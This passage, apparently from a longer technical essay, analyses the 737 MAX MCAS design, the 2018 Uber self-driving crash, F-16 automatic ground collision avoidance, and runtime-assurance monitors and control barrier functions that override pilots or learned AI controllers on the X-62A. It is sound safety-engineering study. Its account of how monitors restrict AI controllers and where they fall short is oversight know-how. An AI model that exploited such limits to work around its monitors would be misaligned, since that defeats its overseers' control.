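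Boeing had seen a milder form of this problem. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim. One engineer told a colleague that he did not think it was a safety issue, except that pilots could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Participants in a review meeting decided that no redesign was necessary. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. By the arithmetic above, that judgment is correct only when r is 2.5.

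### One sensor and four seconds

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them from flight to flight. These sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

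In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. Six months later another engineer told colleagues that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty, but it had no check for faulty data.

Boeing relied on the pilots to limit the consequences of an unwanted activation. It assumed that they would recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar failure in which the trim motor keeps running, and respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test of a stabiliser runaway, one pilot responded in that time with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this finding in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but the committee found no sign that the company had shared it with the FAA.

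The larger limit made slow reactions more dangerous:

| Time before the pilot intervenes | Movement with a 0.6° limit | Movement with a 2.5° limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54° | 0.54° |
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.08° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Under the old limit, the first activation ended in less than four seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond faced no more movement than one who took four. Under the new limit, the slower pilot faced more than twice as much movement.

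The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, also found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the stabiliser movement, but not to the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. On the Lion Air flight, the bad sensor also caused a stall warning and false readings of airspeed and altitude. The joint review found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots react.

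Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column.

### The redesign, limit by limit

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made new flight-control software compulsory, along with changes to wiring, cockpit displays and pilot procedures. Each of the main software changes removed a particular fault:

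| Fault in the original design | New limit |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS switches off if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5° |
| The pilot's trimming reset MCAS | One activation for each period of high angle of attack, with a total of at most 2.5° |
| MCAS ignored how far the stabiliser had already moved | MCAS switches off before the stabiliser overpowers the elevator |
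| A flight-computer fault could move the stabiliser until a pilot reacted | Each computer checks the other's trim commands and can block them |

The sensor threshold is a compromise because the two sensors normally differ a little, due to their tolerances and the airflow around the nose, and a tighter threshold would switch MCAS off unnecessarily. With only two sensors, the software cannot identify which one is wrong, as a two-out-of-three arrangement could. When they disagree by more than the threshold, it therefore disables both MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight. This is an acceptable safe state because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

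The comparison between the two sensors does not cover every case. If the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS keeps working with the other, and a second failure on the same flight could then activate it wrongly. The FAA considers this extremely improbable, and the new software would allow only one activation.

Pilots can now pause MCAS with the trim switch, but they cannot reset it. After a pause, MCAS can use only what remains of its original allowance. Once that is used up, it can act again only after the measured angle of attack falls well below the threshold and then rises past it. A sensor stuck at a high reading therefore cannot produce repeated commands.

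The third change replaces a limit on each command with a limit on the stabiliser's resulting position. The software compares this position with the stabiliser's position when MCAS first activated. If the difference becomes too large, MCAS shuts down while the pilot can still keep the aircraft level with the control column alone. The FAA does not expect this limit ever to operate, because the other changes should stop MCAS first. It would still protect the aircraft if MCAS activated repeatedly for an unforeseen reason.

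The check between computers came from a wider review of the trim system, which found an extremely remote fault that needed a quick response from the pilots. Each computer now blocks the other's trim commands once they have differed from its own calculation for a total of one second. At MCAS's speed, the stabiliser moves only 0.27 degrees in that time.

Boeing also corrected an alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree. The alert was meant to be standard but had worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) reports that U.S. airlines had to provide simulator training on MCAS failures. One of Boeing's main aims for the MAX had been to let pilots of the older 737 switch to it without simulator training.

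### Design, certification, maintenance and crew

Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, identified the widest range of causes. AirlineRatings reports that they found shortcomings in design and certification combined with maintenance problems and pilot errors. A workshop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft during an earlier repair, and the investigators could not determine whether technicians had tested it properly when they installed it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* also describes criticism of the airline's manuals and hazard reporting, and of the captain's handling of a stall in a 2015 assessment. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) includes a notice that its purpose is not to assign blame or liability.

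The House committee placed most of the responsibility on Boeing's engineering assumptions and management, and on weak FAA oversight. The FAA's return-to-service review covers problems related to the aircraft's design. It leaves airline maintenance practices and the effectiveness of pilot training to other bodies, so the omission of those factors is not evidence that they were unimportant.

The FAA and the NTSB also drew different conclusions from the crews' actions. The Lion Air aircraft that crashed had developed the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. After the first crash, the FAA concluded that an average crew could deal with the failure using existing procedures. The NTSB compared the earlier flight with the two that crashed and found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. It argued that designers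 should limit the consequences of any human error.

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the second crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report gave too little weight to the crew's performance. One crew's success shows that recovery was possible, but not that pilots would recover reliably enough to be the main protection against a single faulty sensor.

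### Later changes in US certification

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA details, including possible failures, of any system that can operate a safety-critical flight control without a pilot's command. They must also report later design changes that would materially alter those details. This requirement would make it hard to leave out an increase like the one from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

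The Act also bars the FAA from delegating the review of a safety assessment for critical design features to the manufacturer until the FAA has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. On the MAX, those assumptions would have included the four-second pilot response.

In August 2024 the FAA revised its system-safety rules for large aircraft. The rules now state explicitly that no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, a principle previously found in FAA guidance. They also restrict designs in which a hidden fault could leave the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe.

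The ban on single failures depends on the manufacturer's hazard rating, so it would not have prevented Boeing from using one sensor while the company rated an unwanted activation as only "major". The Act's check on assumptions about human behaviour addresses that weakness more directly, because Boeing's rating depended on how quickly it expected pilots to respond.

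## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash: hard braking left to the human operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software could brake by itself, but only up to a configured limit. If avoiding a collision required harder braking, Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over.

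The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and driving software. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the data the car recorded.

### From detection to impact

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Events |
|---|---|---|
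| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | The classification changes to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | It alternates several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | It changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
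| 1.2 | 43.2 | It changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The vehicle slowed slightly before the alert because of a planned right turn at the next junction. The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Every time the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking across the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software predicted a collision 4.4 seconds after first detecting her, 1.2 seconds before impact.

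### The limits on braking

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, describes two limits Uber set on the software's braking. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), and it could increase braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, a jerk limit of 5 m/s³. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could not avoid a collision without exceeding one of these limits.

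When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. No alert sounded when the delay began.

If the hazard was still there after one second and the car could now avoid it within the limits, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed. If the car could not avoid it, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without using maximum braking to make the impact less severe.

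Uber told investigators it was worried that the software would detect a hazard that did not exist and make an extreme manoeuvre. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by KQED, described the purpose of leaving hard braking to the operator as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22.3 m from the point of impact when the emergency began. The table gives the car's estimated speed at that point if it had started braking immediately.

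| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
| 0.92 g at once, the most the car could achieve on that road | stops after about 21 m |

The last two rows are idealised, because real brakes need a moment to build up force.

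The jerk limit mattered more than the deceleration limit. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would have reached Herzberg before then, so raising the deceleration limit alone would have changed nothing. Raising the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, as Uber later did, would have cut the car's energy at impact to about a third of what it was.

The one-second delay was just as important. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, braking within the jerk limit could have reduced the speed by only ½ × 5 × 0.2² = 0.1 m/s. Letting the software brake to lessen an impact would therefore have achieved almost nothing if it still had to wait a second first.

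### The time left for the operator

At 20 m/s, or about 45 mph, the car needed about 42 m to stop within Uber's limits and about 22 m with the hardest braking the road allowed. Once an obstacle was less than about 42 m away, the software could no longer stop the car in time. The operator still could, but only by braking fully within the next 20 m, which the car would cover in one second.

One second is enough only for an operator who has already seen the hazard and is about to brake. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the same operator took control three seconds after an alert that the automated system was disengaging. In the Boeing simulator test described earlier, one pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser.

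Uber's arrangement therefore depended on the operator noticing hazards before the software did. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure is counted from when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, and the higher one from when the radar first detected her. Investigators found that nothing blocked the operator's view and that the street lighting was sufficient.

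The software had much less time to respond because it recognised the danger late. In Uber's simulation with revised software, the car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Even under the old braking limits, the car would have needed less than half that distance to stop.

### Operator attention and company oversight

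The operator was streaming a television show on her phone during the drive. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, during an earlier lap on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds and looked up again about one second before impact.

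The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. It also cited pedestrian Elaine Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

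In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green disputes the NTSB's choice of probable cause, arguing that the operator's loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips around the test route. The NTSB's own finding that people are very poor at watching automation for failures partly supports him. But watching a television show was a deliberate breach of Uber's phone policy and went beyond the gradual loss of attention that Green describes. The operator can be at fault for the breach, and Uber can also be at fault for relying on constant attention as its main protection.

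The one-in-ten failure rate for chemical plant operators applies only when they have a clear alarm and enough time to act. Uber's operator had neither when the emergency began. People who approve commands from language-model agents can become less attentive in the same way.

Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found that 18 operators had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

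Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet made the recording easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody sat beside her to notice when she stopped watching. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time.

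### The disabled Volvo braking system

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's modifications switched both off whenever its software was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands from the two systems.

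After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 cases and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. In most of the successful cases it didn't need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

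The simulation assumed perfect sensors. Volvo's pedestrian protection worked at speeds up to 43 mph, and the test car was travelling slightly faster. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

After the crash, Uber and Volvo resolved the engineering conflict between their systems. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies agreed when each system's braking commands would take priority. Both systems could then run at the same time, and Volvo's could act even when Uber's software misclassified a person.

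### False alarms and missed hazards

Needless hard braking can cause crashes. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the one in front brakes at 9 m/s², a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 9 m/s² needs a gap of 30 m to avoid a collision. If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s² and the driver behind responds in the same way, a gap of about 8 m is enough.

Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents involving its cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. Other vehicles hit the test car from behind in 25 of them. The records do not show how many of these crashes followed needless braking, so they cannot be used to measure the harm it caused.

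False alarms can also greatly outnumber real emergencies. If a car met one real emergency in 10,000 hours but its software falsely detected one every ten hours, the car would brake hard 1,000 times without reason for every time it needed to. Waiting a second before braking filters out any false alarm that disappears within that second. Engineers who design automatic recovery systems for fighter aircraft face the same problem and limit how often their systems may intervene unnecessarily.

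Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who describes more cautious software as safer but less comfortable for passengers. Comfort was a weak reason to limit hard braking by March 2018, because Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months earlier. The danger that hard braking poses to people in following vehicles is a better reason.

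The danger of a rear-end collision after a false alarm could justify a brief check before the hardest braking, but it does not justify doing nothing during the check. Braking at 4 m/s² throughout the one-second check would have reduced the car's speed by about 9 mph, and the software could have released the brakes if the alarm had proved false. It could also have warned the operator at once, since a warning cannot cause a rear-end collision, although frequent false warnings would teach operators to ignore them.

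The argument against needless braking also weakens once a collision is certain. A following car might still hit the test car, but any reduction in speed makes the first impact less severe. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in software under development, but it objected to combining this with not braking when a crash was unavoidable, especially after Uber had disabled Volvo's system.

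### Changes at Uber

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It shortened the one-second suppression in stages and then removed it. The new software braked in an emergency even when braking could only make the impact less severe. It also kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

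Test cars again carried two people. When the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two, and created a safety department separate from its development and testing teams.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. But it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, so this result does not show how often the software would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

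### UN rules on emergency braking and takeover

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. It treats a collision as imminent when the car cannot avoid it by braking at less than 5 m/s². The system must then brake harder, as hard as the car can if necessary, to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. Uber's system handed control to the operator at the corresponding point.

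The regulation has a separate rule for ordinary takeovers. After the system prompts the driver to resume control, it generally must keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car, though it may stop sooner after a severe failure. Ten seconds is far longer than the one second available to Uber's operator, and the car continues to brake for hazards during that time.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries certify vehicles under different systems. One is a global technical regulation, on which NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, had invited public comments in its *Notice and Request for Comment*. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, was still in its objection period in early October 2026. Under the United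 Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, under the draft technical regulation, an automated system must aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. This would rule out Uber's policy of withholding maximum braking once a crash was unavoidable. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements, so it does not specify how hard a car must brake or how long it may spend checking for a false alarm. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the general standard as driving at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

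GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that, under the new rules, regulators will rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough), and less on pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer can therefore choose its own balance between false alarms and missed hazards, but has to defend it with evidence.

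Some automated systems may hand control to a person in the car, known in the rules as a fallback user. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the drafters had not fully worked out how fallback should differ between these systems and the other class covered by the rules, and left an explanation for later. A related proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2026), would let manufacturers disable the driver's braking controls while the automated system is driving. In a car designed that way, the software would have to do all the emergency braking.

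## Fighter aircraft: automatic takeover from a pilot or a learned controller

Uber's software left the hardest braking to a person. By contrast, many F-16 fighters have a system that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and gives it back once the danger has passed.

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor can override the primary controller, which may be a pilot or a program that nobody can fully verify. Since 2022 the US Air Force has used a similar arrangement to test neural networks that fly a modified F-16.

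### The F-16's automatic recovery

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times normal gravity). His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). His instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times by radio to recover. At about the third call, the aircraft rolled level and pulled up by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

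The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved him. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. While the pilot flies, the system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

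A simplified calculation shows how low the takeover can be. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive. It is descending at 200 × sin 30° = 100 m/s, so a delay of one second, while it responds and rolls level, costs 100 m. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the 5 g pull. The remaining 4 g, or 39.2 m/s², bends the path into an arc of radius:

r = v² / a = 200² / 39.2 = 1,020 m

The aircraft loses r (1 − cos 30°) = 137 m while levelling out. It loses about 240 m over the whole recovery, so the system must take over no lower than that height plus a margin for errors.

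The height needed depends strongly on speed and dive angle, so no single altitude would work as the limit. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, reports that the Arizona recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots (about 335 m/s). The rate of descent implies a dive of roughly 55 degrees or steeper. At that speed and angle, the formula gives a height loss of about 1,200 m (4,000 feet) in the pull-up alone.

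### A threshold set by what pilots would tolerate

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, for example to fire at a target. A system that took over too early would spoil these attacks, so its designers had to define "too early".

The designers measured each takeover by the time available, which is how much longer the system could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. The designers used these results to choose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A takeover with less time available counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

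This criterion puts a ceiling on the takeover height, and the physics of the pull-up sets the floor:

| Speed and dive angle | Lost in the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Lowest takeover | Highest takeover without nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s, 5° | 17 m | 4 m | 21 m | 47 m |
| 200 m/s, 30° | 100 m | 137 m | 237 m | 387 m |
| 200 m/s, 60° | 173 m | 510 m | 683 m | 943 m |
| 300 m/s, 30° | 150 m | 307 m | 457 m | 682 m |

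The combined error in the map, the navigation and the predicted path must be smaller than the difference between the last two columns. That difference is 150 m in the 30-degree dive at 200 m/s but only 26 m in the 5-degree dive, where a 30 m error in the terrain map would make it impossible to guarantee both a safe recovery and no nuisance activations. Auto GCAS therefore has a normal mode, with buffers that suit most flying, and a second mode for low-level flight, with smaller buffers and less protection.

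Auto GCAS waits only as long as a full recovery remains possible, unlike Uber's software with its fixed one-second delay.

### Why preventing collisions came third

Hobbs and colleagues list the designers' priorities in order: first do no harm, then do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. They consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

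"Do no harm" keeps the system from acting during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when the wing is close to a stall. The pilot can interrupt a recovery. "Do not interfere" blocks recoveries during landing and lets the pilot turn the system off.

The first priority also determines how Auto GCAS responds to faults. If it detects a fault in equipment it depends on, it does nothing and leaves the pilot to fly. An aircraft has no safe default like a fuel valve that closes when the power fails, and a recovery based on a faulty navigation signal could roll it upside down and pull it into the ground.

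Lift designers, by contrast, can accept many false alarms to avoid one missed detection. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a door that reopens needlessly does little harm, whereas one that fails to detect a person can injure somebody.

### Aircraft saved, and aircraft still without the system

Flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests were representative of real emergencies, the true failure rate is probably below about one in 560. But test pilots chose the conditions, so the results are weak evidence about situations they did not try.

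The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, one of whom was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had it, and the F-35 followed in 2019.

The latest official count, on the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. On these figures, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths, though this relies on the developer's own estimate.

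Older aircraft are harder to equip. *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (NOWnews, 2026) reports that on 8 December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness in an F-16V without an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before another pilot's radio calls woke him. A month later another F-16V disappeared off Taiwan's east coast. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reports that 139 of the country's jets lacked Auto GCAS, partly because it is digital and their flight controls are based on analogue systems. The defence minister promised to equip them all by 2027.

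It is uncertain whether Auto GCAS would have saved the second aircraft. Its pilot had reported a software problem, and a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed.

Other forces are adopting automatic recovery. The US Navy will install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin will supply Israel's F-16s with a system that can take control in an emergency.

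### The Simplex arrangement

Auto GCAS is an example of a design called Simplex, which switches between a primary controller and a simpler backup. The monitor repeats the same check many times during a flight:

1. It takes the primary controller's command and predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later.
2. From that predicted point, it simulates the backup manoeuvre.
3. If the manoeuvre stays within every limit and ends in a condition that the aircraft can maintain, such as level flight above the terrain, the command goes through.
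4. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The monitor accepts a command only if it predicts that the backup will still work afterwards, so when it rejects one, the aircraft is still at a point from which the backup works. If the aircraft starts at such a point and the predictions are correct, it stays in the safe region whatever the primary controller commands.

The safe region excludes states in which the aircraft has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. An aircraft 200 m above the ground in the 30-degree dive is in such a state because it needs 240 m to recover. The monitor has to keep the aircraft out of these states, just as a robot under separation monitoring must begin braking while it can still stop in time.

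Because the check does not depend on how the primary controller works, engineers can replace that controller without verifying the monitor again. Even the backup can be a neural network if the monitor checks each path it proposes. When the network fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last path that passed the check. ASTM has published a standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft, originally based on Simplex.

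Hobbs and colleagues caution that the method still requires some confidence in the primary controller, because a bad one could keep triggering the backup and never finish its task.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to fly with experimental controls. In early December 2022, developers in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded AI software into it and made several flights over several days. DARPA (2023) says the flights showed that AI agents can control a full-scale fighter.

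The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits that define a safe flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly. If the aircraft exceeds a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller and a pilot takes over. The pilots on board can also disconnect the controller themselves. Engineers had proven the safety trip system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the Air Force had previously prohibited machine learning because of the high risk and the lack of independent control.

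Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself, so it can save an unconscious pilot, whereas a safety trip that returns control to a human needs someone ready to fly. The X-62A carries test pilots for this purpose. Uber's lone operator was a much weaker version of the same protection.

Keeping the trips separate let developers change the AI quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Aerospace America reports that developers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. They also switched between agents from different suppliers.

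In September 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could hardly have corrected a wrong turn that quickly, so the tests must also have depended on keeping the two flight paths apart.

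The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, an agent that needed a takeover on one flight in eight, on average, would still have had about a 6% chance of completing them without one. The takeover count also excludes automatic disconnections, which would show how often an agent reached a limit. The Air Force and DARPA have not disclosed how often the agents won.

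Tests in April 2026 added real sensor data, whereas earlier flights typically used simulated inputs (New Atlas, *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*). An infrared sensor tracked a real T-38 jet, and an AI agent steered the X-62A into position to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) and D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) both report 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin does not give the number of attempts, so the figure is not a success rate. A human safety pilot was again on board.

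A parallel series of tests covered both an outside supplier's agent and improved rules to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The release does not report how well the rules worked.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor leaves the pilot or learned controller unrestricted until the last moment, then takes over completely. If it withdraws too soon, control can switch rapidly back and forth between them. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing the recovery maneuver until the way ahead is clear. Another approach tightens the restrictions gradually as the danger increases.

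Engineers first choose a quantity h that is zero or more in the safe region and negative outside it. They then allow only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition therefore lets h fall quickly when the aircraft is far from the boundary, but h cannot fall at all at the boundary, so the aircraft cannot cross it. If there is always a permitted command that satisfies the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

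In the dive example, h can be the height to spare, meaning the actual height minus the 137 m needed for the pull-up. (This ignores the one-second delay.) With no pull, the aircraft loses 100 m of spare height a second. With the full net pull of 4 g it loses none, because the height still needed for the recovery shrinks exactly as fast as the aircraft descends. The full pull therefore always satisfies the condition. If α(h) = kh, the smallest permitted net pull is 4 × (1 − kh/100) g, or zero where this is negative:

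| Height to spare | Least pull if k = 0.5 per second | Least pull if k = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | none | none |
| 100 m | 2 g | none |
| 50 m | 3 g | none |
| 25 m | 3.5 g | 2 g |
| 0 m | 4 g | 4 g |

A filter then chooses the permitted command closest to what the pilot or AI requested. It first corrects the request 1/k seconds before the last possible moment, which is two seconds for k = 0.5 and half a second for k = 2. k would have to be at least 0.67 to meet the 1.5-second nuisance criterion. However, pilots in the 1995 study were judging an abrupt recovery and might accept a gentle correction earlier.

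Finding a suitable h is the hard part. For a complicated aircraft, engineers may have no formula for the height to spare, so the filter can simulate the backup manoeuvre and use the smallest margin along that path as h.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this approach on the X-62A in September 2024. Their backup was a level 180-degree turn. Instead of searching for the closest permitted command, their software mixed the pilot's command with the backup's:

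command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is 1 at the boundary and falls exponentially as the margin grows. For example, if λ is one half at a margin of 100 m, it is one quarter at 200 m.

A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and tried to break the limits. In one, the software enforced an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. In others, it turned the aircraft along the edge of a forbidden area while the pilot tried to steer into it. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and area limits throughout.

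The force on the pilot briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between him and the backup. A stronger backup would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The software also began to intervene fairly far from the floor.

The method treats an AI's commands the same way as a pilot's, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot. An agent trained for performance might fly along the boundary for much longer than a test pilot does. Engineers are applying similar filters to robot foundation models, which a later section covers.

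### What the guarantee assumes

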